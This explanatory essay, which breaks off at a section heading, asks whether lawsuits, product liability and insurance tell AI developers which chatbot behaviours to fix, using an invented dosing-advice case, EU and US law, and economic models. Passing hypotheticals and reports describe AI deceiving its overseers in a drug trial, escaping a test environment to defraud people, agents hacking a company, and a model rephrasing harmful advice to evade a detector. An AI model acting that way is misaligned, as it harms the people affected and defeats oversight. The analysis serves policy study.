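# Whether legal liability tells AI developers which behaviors to change

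## What liability is and what a useful signal would contain

Legal liability is the obligation to pay for harm one has caused. In most countries, a person injured by a product can sue the company that made it for damages. Lawmakers expect these payments to compensate victims and give companies a reason to make safer products. Some politicians and legal scholars want liability to do the same for artificial intelligence. They reason that a developer that has to pay when its system hurts someone will work out how to prevent such harm.

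That reasoning leaves out a step. The developer has to find out which behavior of its system to change, and early enough for the change to help. Having to pay damages gives it a reason to investigate, but may provide very little information about which behavior to change. How much a developer can learn from lawsuits, product liability and insurance premiums is mostly an empirical question, and the stakes are easiest to see by following a single claim.

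### One claim from start to finish

Suppose that Martin, who takes a blood thinner, forgets a dose and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot tells him to take double tablets for the next two days. He follows the advice, bleeds into his brain, and survives with damage that ends his working life. (The case is invented, though American courts already have real suits over chatbots before them.)

Martin's family sues the developer in a state court. Their claim is a *tort*, a civil wrong other than breach of contract for which the injured person can sue for compensation, called *damages*. Here damages would cover hospital bills, lost wages and perhaps pain and suffering. The family's lawyers can argue *negligence*, meaning the developer failed to take reasonable care, for instance by releasing the model without testing it on common questions about medicines. Or they can argue *strict liability*,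 under which the developer pays whether or not it took care.

Strict liability is the usual rule in *product liability*, the part of tort law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. It still requires a defect. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list the kinds that American law recognizes, and each would fit a different version of Martin's case:

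- *Manufacturing defect.* The item differs from what the maker intended. Perhaps a server loaded a damaged copy of the model, and only that copy gave bad dosing advice.
- *Design defect.* Every copy works as intended, and the intended design is unsafe. The model answers dosing questions with full confidence when it could have sent Martin to a pharmacist.
- *Warning defect.* The instructions are inadequate. Nothing on the screen told Martin not to rely on the chatbot for doses.

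In design cases the two theories overlap because, as Gabison and Xian point out, courts may compare the product with existing alternative designs, and that comparison is much like asking whether the developer took reasonable care. A family that has to point to a safer alternative must describe it, so its complaint includes a proposed fix that developers can learn from. There is also some doubt about whether a chatbot is a product, since software has features of both goods and services. Harm from a service usually leads to a negligence claim.

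The case then reaches *discovery*, the stage in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. The family asks for the log of Martin's conversation, the safety tests from before release, and internal messages about medical answers. The company has to search for these records, possibly for the first time. Suppose it finds 212 other conversations in which the model gave the same advice.

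The developer would rather not show that number to a jury, so it offers a *settlement*, a contract in which the family drops the suit in exchange for money, often on confidential terms. They agree on $2 million. The developer has *liability insurance*, under which an insurer covers damages and legal costs within agreed limits in return for a premium. Under this policy the developer pays the first $250,000 and the insurer pays the other $1.75 million. The premium may go up at the next renewal. Two and a half years have passed since Martin typed his question, and the developer has replaced the model more than once.

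The company may never learn why it happened. The engineer who pulled the 212 conversations might report them to the people who train the model, who would then find the cause. Or the lawyers might keep the results of the search to themselves, in which case the finance department would book $250,000 and the training team would never hear about Martin. The second outcome is plausible. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that when insurers cover computer break-ins, the lawyers they supply to oversee an investigation sometimes don't want its findings on record, because the other side could use them in court. This evidence comes from cybersecurity, but a lawyer defending an AI developer would have the same motive.

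If the training team does hear about it, it has several things it can change:

- the training of the model;
- the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation;
- the filters, separate programs that block certain questions or answers;
- who may use the product;
- whether the product stays on sale.

These fixes differ greatly in cost and speed. A filter on dosing questions might take days, while retraining might take months and disturb other behavior. "The model recommends doubling blood thinners after a missed dose, and did so 212 times" narrows the choice considerably, whereas "the chatbot injured a user" is compatible with every fix on the list.

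### The bill and the lesson

By the end of Martin's case, the company has received two signals. The *cost signal* is what a firm learns from the amount it pays or expects to pay in damages, legal costs and premiums. The *information signal* is what it learns from a claim's account of what happened, to whom, and through which behavior.

A lawsuit can show a developer what went wrong without giving it much financial reason to change, or the reverse. If Martin's family had lost at trial, perhaps because the jury decided that he should have called his doctor, the developer would have paid little beyond its lawyers' fees but would still know about the 212 conversations. A jury could also award $40 million on a verdict form that doesn't require it to identify which part of the design was at fault. The developer would then have a strong reason to change something but little idea what to change.

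Insurance can weaken both signals. It absorbs most of the payment, and the rest reaches the developer through the premium. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers mostly set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, since they had no good way to measure how well a customer protected itself. A company that spent more on security often got no discount. If AI insurers price the same way, a developer that fixes its dosing advice will pay the same premium as one that does not.

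How much the information signal matters depends on what the developer could have found out by itself, and much of the disagreement about liability as a safety tool is about this. Developers hold the logs, the test results and the model, so one could argue that a company with enough money at stake will do its own searching, and that the cost signal is nearly sufficient. The opposite view is that the developer does not know which of many behaviors to search for until somebody gets hurt and complains, so the content of the complaint is the valuable part of the signal.

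### Four tests for a signal

*Specificity* is how narrowly a signal identifies the behavior that should change. A complaint that quotes Martin's conversation word for word is specific, unlike a 20% rise in premiums for every AI company after a bad year for insurers.

*Timeliness* is whether a signal arrives while the firm can still change the system that caused the harm. A letter from the family's lawyer three weeks after the injury passes, as the same model is still answering questions. A verdict four years later, on a model that nobody runs any more, fails. (It may still have some value, since a newer model can inherit a fault from the data or methods that produced the old one. But the developer then has to check whether the lesson carries over.)

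*Coverage* is the share of harms that produce any signal. It is high for crashes of self-driving cars, which Schwarcz and Wolff note are public and very hard to keep secret. They contrast these crashes with an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to find a weakness in software and write a program that exploits it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, and so never sue the developer.

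*Accuracy* is how well a signal separates harmful or careless behavior from the rest. The signal is accurate if a court reads the logs, finds that the user misread the chatbot's correct advice, and dismisses the case. If a developer settles a baseless claim because a trial would cost more, the signal is a false alarm. The opposite error occurs when a family with a good case loses for lack of proof. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI makes this second error more likely, because opaque systems and long chains of companies between the model and the user make it hard for an injured person to show carelessness, a defect or a causal link.

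The same tests apply to the alternatives to liability. *Direct regulation* means that a public authority sets rules in advance and can punish a breach even when nobody has been harmed. An *incident report* is an account of a harmful event sent to a regulator or a shared database. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If Martin's daughter is a nurse and takes the tablets out of his hand, that is a near miss. The chatbot's behavior is as dangerous as if he had been injured, but without an injury there are no damages to claim, so tort law produces no signal.

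### The law in the European Union

As of 6 December 2026, the EU is three days from replacing its 1985 product liability law with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive. The new directive applies to products that a company first places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old law. Many summaries give the date as "after 9 December", which was the original wording. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected it, closing a one-day gap in which new products would have fallen under neither law.

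A directive requires governments to write its rules into national law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria was late, and its bill had not yet reached parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, add that this includes AI systems and software used over the internet, and that an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. A manufacturer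 that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for any harm that behavior causes.

So if Martin lived in Munich and used a chatbot that came out in 2027, his family would not have to show carelessness. But they might have a different problem, because according to the recitals, information is not a product and the rules do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is information, like a page in a medical handbook, or the running of a piece of software. The recitals also mention that software can cause damage "through its execution", which seems to favor the family, but they do not address chatbot answers directly.

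Several provisions of the European Parliament and Council directive bear on the four tests, with mixed effects. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume a defect unless the developer can rebut the presumption. That strengthens the information signal, since somebody has to search the logs. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Under the recitals, a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to qualify. More victims should therefore win, which improves coverage, but the signal probably becomes less specific because a court can order payment without anyone having worked out what went wrong inside the model.

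On timeliness, a manufacturer that can still update its software is liable for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Releasing an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a developer can fix a fault without conceding the case. But claims can come late. The injured person has three years to bring a claim, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The outer limit is ten years from the product's launch, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

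The directive also excludes some harms. Only natural persons can recover, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. They cannot recover for property they use exclusively for professional purposes, or for data they use even partly for such purposes. Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, though other laws may cover them.

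In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission expected no agreement among governments and withdrew the proposal in October 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of these members wants the act to cover testing and development as well. The Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons, so a company in Hugging Face's position would receive no compensation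 under it. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, is enough.

### The law in the United States

American tort law is state law, and the states have not harmonized their rules. Gabison and Xian therefore work from the Restatements, scholarly summaries of the law that judges often consult.

The best-known state statutes on advanced AI use tools other than liability. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that relied heavily on liability, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, a transparency law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes how liability provisions were dropped during the negotiations. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people, but this cap does not limit damages to victims. Illinois passed a law modeled on California's and New York's in July 2026. The American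 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In September 2026 California added two more laws, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as rules for auditors and verification organizations.

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress drafted bills that would directly change liability. Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September those talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy then introduced a narrower bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those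 agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A House Democrat circulated a broader draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In late October these were still proposals. Without such a statute, Martin's family would depend on their state's ordinary tort law, including how its courts decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

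## What economic models say liability can achieve

Economists usually treat an accident as a cost that one party imposes on another. A developer decides how thoroughly to test its chatbot, and if it tests too little, people like Martin bear most of the harm. Liability makes the developer pay for that harm. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when this leads a firm to take the right amount of care. In their simplest model, it can do so without a court specifying which behavior should change.

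### The accident model

The standard version, as Shavell (2005) sets it out in *Liability for Accidents*, has one firm and one kind of accident. The firm spends an amount *x* on care. An accident happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident causes a loss of *L*. The expected cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

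and the efficient level of care is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Suppose an accident causes $2 million in harm, the size of the settlement in Martin's case, and the developer can choose among three levels of testing. The figures are invented.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Cost to society | Firm's cost under strict liability | Firm's cost under negligence (standard: $50,000 of care) |
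|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $50,000 | 4% | $80,000 | $130,000 | $130,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | 3% | $60,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $100,000 |

Strict liability and negligence can both lead a firm to spend the efficient amount on care, which here is $50,000. A strictly liable firm pays for every accident, so its costs equal society's and it also spends $50,000. Under negligence, a firm owes damages only if its care fell short of the court's standard. If the court sets that standard at $50,000, the firm does best to spend exactly that much, because spending less would make it liable for the whole loss and spending more would gain it nothing.

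Negligence requires a court to know more than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine how much care was worthwhile and how much the firm took, so the standard leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For a developer, it might be how attentively staff read through failed test cases. A strictly liable firm still has a reason to take such precautions, because it pays for the accidents that result if it doesn't.

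Negligence also lets a careful firm engage in too much risky activity. In the table, a firm that spends $50,000 still causes $80,000 of expected harm. Victims bear that harm under negligence, so the firm may launch a product whose benefits are smaller than the harm. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for the harm, so it would count the $80,000 when deciding whether to launch.

Firms should learn more from successful claims under strict liability than under negligence, although the model was not designed to study learning. If negligence law works perfectly, every firm meets the standard and nobody wins a claim. Under strict liability, there are successful claims for as long as accidents happen.

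### Why a court might not need to name the fix

The model supports a strong argument that liability needs no information signal at all. It runs as follows:

1. A firm that pays for all the harm its product does gains from every repair that costs less than the harm it prevents. Shavell notes that the result still holds when care has many components, so the firm has the right incentive for each behavior of its system.
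2. The firm knows its product better than any court or agency does.
3. It does not have to wait for a verdict, because the expectation of paying is enough to make it look for faults before release.
4. The court therefore only has to send an accurate bill, and the firm will find the cheapest fix by itself.

This argument is especially attractive for AI because judges know little about training language models, and if it is right, they don't need to. Liability would also give firms a reason to look for fixes that nobody has invented yet, which a regulator could not have written into a rule.

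The argument is valid, but it assumes that the firm can trace harm to a behavior, that its payments track the harm, and that it has the money to pay. Under a negligence rule, the argument also assumes that the firm knows the legal standard.

### Two behaviors and one bill

Suppose a chatbot has two faults. Behavior A, bad dosing advice, causes $8 million of harm a year and would cost $6 million a year to fix. Behavior B, bad advice about household chemicals, causes $2 million of harm a year and would cost $3 million a year to fix.

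| What the firm fixes | Cost of fixes | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| A only | $6m | $2m | $8m |
| B only | $3m | $8m | $11m |
| Both | $9m | $0 | $9m |

A firm with an itemized bill fixes A and leaves B alone, which is the best outcome. If the firm sees only the $10 million total, it might assume, lacking better information, that each behavior causes half of it. It would then expect to save $5 million by fixing either one. Since fixing A costs $6 million and fixing B costs $3 million, it fixes only B. Its total cost, including the fix, rises to $11 million, which is more than if it had done nothing.

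A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that the firm would investigate rather than guess. Correct attribution is worth $3 million a year to it, the difference between $11 million and $8 million, which would pay for a lot of log reading. If the firm fixed B by mistake, it would notice when the next year's bill came to $8 million instead of the expected $5 million. This reply is convincing when claims are steady and the logs show what happened. But if the bill swings by several million dollars from year to year by chance, or if the harm happens days later and outside the chat, the firm may keep fixing the wrong thing for some time.

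The reply also depends on the firm paying for most of the harm. If only one harm in five leads to payment, A costs the firm $1.6 million a year and B costs it $400,000. A repair costs $3 million, so the firm fixes neither, even if it can attribute every harm correctly. It also has no reason to investigate the causes, because the whole $2 million bill is less than the price of one repair.

Shavell gives the textbook remedy for harms that go unpaid, which is to divide the damages by the probability of having to pay them. Here the court would multiply each award by five, returning the expected bill to $10 million. The firm would then fix A if the bill were itemized. If it were not, a firm that splits the bill evenly would go back to fixing B, and the total would rise from $10 million to $11 million. In this example, higher damages therefore make matters worse unless the firm also learns where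 the harm comes from.

### Harm that never reaches the bill

The simplest reason injured people don't collect damages is that suing would cost more than they would recover. In Shavell's example, a victim is certain to suffer $100 of harm unless the injurer takes a $1 precaution, which would cut the chance of harm to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, so the victim doesn't sue, and the injurer doesn't take the precaution. A chatbot that caused each of a million users a small financial loss would fit this pattern, unless the users could sue together.

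Another obstacle is that courts traditionally require the victim to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the loss. If a firm is 40% likely to have caused the loss in each of a hundred cases, it pays in none of them. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the loss. Shavell shows that this can restore the incentive if the court can estimate the probability.

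Shavell finds that when a firm cannot tell in advance how badly a given victim will suffer, damages based on rough averages work about as well as precise awards. Precision matters more when the firm can foresee the difference, and a developer surely knows that bad advice about drug doses does more harm than a bad film recommendation. Courts sometimes leave out losses that are hard to measure, so a developer that set its priorities by the damages it pays would neglect the behaviors that cause those losses.

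The firm also needs enough money to pay the damages it might owe. Economists call a firm that doesn't have it *judgment-proof*, and such a firm ignores the part of the harm that exceeds its assets. Suppose the developer in the first table has only $600,000. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $60,000 (10% of $600,000) if it takes no care and $74,000 if it spends $50,000 on care, so it takes none. Under negligence, it would still take care, because spending $50,000 removes its liability entirely and costs less than $60,000. With assets under $500,000, it would skip the care under negligence too.

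A legislature could require firms to carry insurance. Shavell finds that this works well if insurers can observe how careful a firm is and set premiums accordingly, but can backfire if they cannot, because the insured firm then has even less reason to be careful. Schwarcz and Wolff present evidence that cyber insurers struggled to measure security, which is discouraging.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that decide the choice between liability and rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI (the most capable models), the first factor probably favors liability, because developers know far more than officials do. The second and third favor regulation where the harm could be so large that the developer couldn't pay for it,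 or so hard to trace that victims might not sue. Running a liability system costs nothing until harm occurs, but is expensive after that. Shavell's survey cites estimates that the system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

### Uncertain standards and unforeseen outputs

Nobody yet knows what reasonable care for a chatbot requires. One might expect firms to respond by doing too little, but Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that uncertainty can push either way. In their model a firm chooses an amount of risk, *r*, that brings it a benefit *B*(*r*) and imposes expected harm *L*(*r*) on others. The firm does not know where the court will draw the line. *F*(*r*) is the probability that the court will find *r* too high, in which case the firm pays for all the harm. Its expected gain is *B*(*r*) − *F*(*r*)*L*(*r*).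 Starting from the efficient level, taking slightly more risk changes that gain at the rate

[1 − *F*(*r*)]*L*′(*r*) − *F*′(*r*)*L*(*r*)

where the primes mark rates of change. The first half of the expression is positive: the firm may escape liability, so it does not bear all of the extra harm. The second half pulls the other way, because extra risk raises the chance of having to pay for everything.

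Whether firms take too much or too little care depends on how uncertain the law is. If firms have a fairly good idea of the standard, a little extra care greatly improves their odds in court, so they take too much. Shavell reports this result and credits it to Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. If the standard could fall anywhere in a wide range, extra care barely changes the odds, and firms take too little. Uncertainty also makes the textbook multiplier, which sets the penalty at harm divided by the probability of punishment, unreliable. Calfee and Craswell found that where firms already tend to overcomply, the right multiplier may be less than one. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, likewise concluded that the textbook formula often misses the best penalty.

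The uncertainty is currently wide for AI, which suggests that developers take too little care overall. Any extra care would probably go into things a court can easily see, such as warnings, refusals and paperwork, whether or not these are the cheapest way to prevent harm.

The unpredictability of AI systems creates a separate difficulty, because the law generally limits damages to the kinds of harm a defendant could have foreseen. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao argues that AI strains the foreseeability test because developers cannot predict which false statement a model will produce or which steps an agent will take.

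Yao takes seriously the usual reply that such failures are foreseeable as a class even if no single one is. Shavell makes a related point about accidents in general. Any accident is very improbable if described in enough detail, so judging foreseeability that way would mean nobody was ever liable. Excusing firms for failures they did not foresee would also give them less reason to find out what their products might do. The reply seems right to me about incentives, but Yao adds that it does not settle how to divide the blame between developer and user. A California law, AB 316, settles only a narrower question, by stopping defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense on its own.

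Judging foreseeability by class makes liability less informative about which behaviors to change. Lawyers for an injured user would want to describe the failure broadly ("the model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice"), because the developer should have foreseen a failure described that way. But engineers need to know the drug, the question and the wrong dose. Yao's proposal would help because it makes the interaction log the main evidence in court.

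### Weil's case for putting tort law at the center

Law professor Gabriel Weil applies this economics to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He starts from the observation that developers impose risks on outsiders without paying for them. A tax would suit a problem like carbon emissions, where the contribution of each ton is fairly clear but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil expects AI harms to be hard to price in advance but easier to trace afterwards.

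In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability because courts ask too narrow a question under negligence. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a big car. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil argues that following established practice is not enough, because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and that only strict liability rewards a developer for going beyond it.

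Weil responds to the complaint that courts are slow by arguing that legislatures should write the liability rules in advance, so that developers can act on what they expect to pay. Weil also wants legislatures to require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that developers face a cost on the day of release.

Weil proposes using *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation, to charge for the risk of catastrophes too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Courts would award them in smaller cases that reveal such a risk. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial tricks and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.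 The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

Weil calls such a case a warning shot or a near miss, though people have to get hurt before anyone can sue. The lawsuit would be unusually informative, because the developer would learn that its system deceives its overseers and under what pressure. The amount of punitive damages is much less certain, because it depends on the jury's estimate of the risk, and expert witnesses could easily disagree about that by a factor of ten. If the jury had put the risk at 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least gets to examine a system that has already failed.

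Current law is also an obstacle, because it generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Courts also dislike punitive awards that are many times the compensation, and here they would be 200 times as large. The scheme also needs many warning shots. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten, they would probably not deter the most extreme risks.

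Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, lists the underfunding of shared safety research first among the problems liability cannot solve. Once a developer discovers a better way to make models safe, its competitors can use the idea too, so each developer has too little reason to pay for the work. A method that costs $12 million to develop and saves five developers $3 million each is worth $15 million, yet none of the five would fund it alone. Even if every firm pays for all the harm it causes, this problem weakens the argument that firms will find the fix themselves. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and philanthropy to fund the missing research.

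### Ball's case against tort law for frontier development

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, accepts much of this. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball agrees that developers should bear some of the costs they impose on others, and would let tort law deal with most harms from the use of AI across the economy. Ball thinks a developer should probably face liability if its model escaped from a test environment and started defrauding people, but objects to making developers pay when customers misuse a model and hurt someone else.

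Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Someone defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and it would make no sense to sue a power company because a customer misused electricity. Ball expects AI to be at least as fundamental and thinks the foreseeability test would give developers little protection. Ball imagines someone who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence and starts selling it. Almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable in some sense, so the seller could be liable for all of it. Yao has the opposite worry, that too little will count as foreseeable. A court could reach either result, depending on how narrowly or broadly it describes the harm.

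Ball gives several reasons why developers may learn little from lawsuits about which behaviors to change. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic and sold with few safeguards. If Manus had injured somebody, Anthropic would have been the easiest target regardless of its share of the blame. Most cases also end in dismissal or settlement, without a trial to establish the facts or a precedent to guide others. In the few that reach a verdict, judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first safety standards for AI, on whatever subjects those cases happened to involve.

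Ball would instead have the government license private bodies to set standards and audit developers every year. A developer that joined and passed its audit would be immune from tort claims over misuse by others, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Auditors could tell a developer what to change before anyone was hurt, but immunity would remove much of the developer's financial reason to look for dangers the auditors missed.

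Ball's complaint about amateur standards is strongest against negligence, the rule in the California bill that Ball criticizes. Under Weil's strict liability, courts would not write standards of care, although juries would have to put a dollar value on catastrophes. The comparison with electricity applies to both rules, but it is less persuasive when the provider can easily tell good uses from bad ones. An AI developer that runs its own model can often see how customers use it, which a power company cannot do, and Ball concedes that acting on the developer may be the most efficient way to stop large-scale fraud. The comparison works better for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer usually cannot monitor their use.

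### Who pays in a chain of companies

Manus raises the question of whether it matters which company in a chain pays. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier invests in safety first. The agencies then negotiate their fees, add their own safety training, and compete for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or penalties.

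Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that value through fees. Weil describes a similar problem with shared research.

Making the supplier liable does not always increase safety investment. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the supplier, the supplier raises its fees to match and safety investment stays the same. Adding new liability raises investment when safety work would prevent most of the accidents in question, but can lower it when safety work would prevent few of them. In that case, the liability mainly reduces profits that could have paid for safety.

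The economic model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. It also assumes that every company knows how much a given amount of safety training will reduce accidents. If companies don't know this, who gets sued could matter a great deal, because a complaint about bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot may never reach the people who trained the AI model.

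## How many claims and how much time a firm needs to learn from them

A company that doesn't know how well its safety training works could try to find out by changing the system and seeing whether fewer people sue. But small numbers of claims vary a lot by chance.

### Counting claims before and after a fix

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot's dosing advice seriously harms 20 users a year and one harm in ten leads to a claim, so the developer receives an average of two claims a year. The developer then makes a change to the model that halves the number of harms, but it doesn't know this yet. Claims will now average one a year.

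The developer would learn very little from counting claims for one year. It would have a 14% chance of seeing no claims even if the fix had done nothing, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more even if the fix had worked.

We can estimate how long the developer has to count by treating the claims as a *Poisson process*, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The standard deviation of a Poisson count grows with its average, but the standard deviation of its square root is about one half whatever the average is, so square roots are easier to compare. Over *T* years, the square root of the count should be close to √(2*T*) at the old rate and √*T* at the new one.

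The developer wants at most a 5% chance of concluding that a useless fix worked. For that, it should only declare success if the square root of the count is at least 1.645 standard deviations below √(2*T*). It also wants an 80% chance of noticing a fix that really did halve the claims, which takes another 0.84 standard deviations. Setting the gap between √(2*T*) and √*T* equal to the sum of these, and solving for *T*, gives

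*T* = [(1.645 + 0.84) / (2(√2 − √1))]² ≈ 9 years

Over nine years, the developer would expect 18 claims at the old rate and nine at the new one, and it would conclude that the fix worked if it got 11 or fewer. (The exact Poisson probabilities for this rule are 5.5% and 80%, so the approximation is good enough.)

This assumes the developer knows the old rate. If it also has to estimate that rate from claims over an equally long period, chance affects both counts and the time doubles. It would need 18 years of claims from before the fix and 18 years from after it.

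| What the firm counts | Yearly rate before the fix | Yearly rate after | Time needed after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, old rate known | 2 | 1 | 9 years |
| Claims, old rate estimated over an equal period | 2 | 1 | 18 years |
| Claims, mixed with two unrelated ones a year | 4 | 3 | 21 years |
| Every serious harm | 20 | 10 | 11 months |
| Claims against a much bigger firm | 200 | 100 | 33 days |
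| Warning events, 10,000 times as common as claims | 20,000 | 10,000 | 8 hours |

A developer that accepted weaker evidence, with a 20% chance of mistaking a useless fix for a working one, would still have to count claims for four years. The time needed depends more on the size of the improvement. A fix that removed the fault completely would take only 18 months to confirm, because at the old rate there is a 5% chance of going that long without a claim. A fix that prevented a tenth of the harm would take about 290 years to confirm.

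The row with unrelated claims shows the effect of poor accuracy. Medical malpractice claims, in which patients say that careless treatment injured them, suggest that a firm will probably receive some unrelated claims. Cohen and Hughes (2007), in *Medical Malpractice Insurance Claims in Seven States, 2000-2004*, found that insurers closed most claims without paying. About a third of claims led to payment in Maine, Missouri and Nevada, and 12% did in Illinois. Not all of the unpaid claims were baseless, but a firm that counts every claim will include some that no fix would have prevented.

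A firm that sees only what it pays learns more slowly than one that counts its claims, because payments vary so much. Cohen and Hughes report median payments in Florida and Missouri of $278,000 to $350,000 for the most severe permanent injuries and $5,000 to $79,000 for temporary or emotional ones. If the standard deviation of payments is as large as their average, the time needed to learn roughly doubles again.

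At 200 claims a year, the firm needs only 33 days. But if one harm in ten leads to a claim, 200 claims a year mean 2,000 seriously injured people, so a firm can learn quickly by counting claims only if it hurts a lot of people. A firm with 20 injuries a year would learn much sooner if it also found the 18 that don't lead to claims, since counting every harm would cut the time needed from nine years to 11 months.

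### Counting warning events

A developer can also count *warning events*, signs of the dangerous behavior that appear whether or not anyone gets hurt. An example is any reply in which the chatbot tells a user to double a dose. At 20,000 a year, there are about 55 of these a day, and a developer can detect a fix that halves them after about eight hours. Because traffic varies with the time of day, a careful developer would run the old and new versions side by side on randomly chosen users. With half the users on each version, the comparison takes about 32 hours.

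Automated monitoring can reveal a side effect faster than a lawsuit could. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew an update to its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The update was supposed to improve the length of the model's answers.

Warning events are a fair stand-in for harm if most of the harm comes through them and a fix leaves the share that end in injury about the same. The detector must also stay the same, or the firm may mistake a change in the detector for a change in the model. A count of replies that tell a user to double a blood thinner meets these conditions fairly well, because following that advice injures people, but a general count of medical questions or rude replies does not.

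A measure that looks good can still mislead when few of the events it counts are dangerous. Suppose 18,000 of the 20,000 bad answers go to people who ask a quick question and then check the leaflet, and two of these people come to harm. The other 2,000 go to people who have talked to the chatbot for weeks and trust it, and 18 of them come to harm. A fix that works only in short conversations could remove 10,000 of the bad answers. The developer would see its warning events halve within a day, but injuries would fall only from 20 a year to about 19. Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of on heart attacks.

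Training a model against the detector can also mislead the developer, because the model may learn to phrase the same bad advice in words the detector misses. The count of warning events would then fall without anyone being safer. So the developer still needs some record of actual injuries to check its warning events against, even if that record is far too small to measure the effect of a fix.

### How long claims take to arrive

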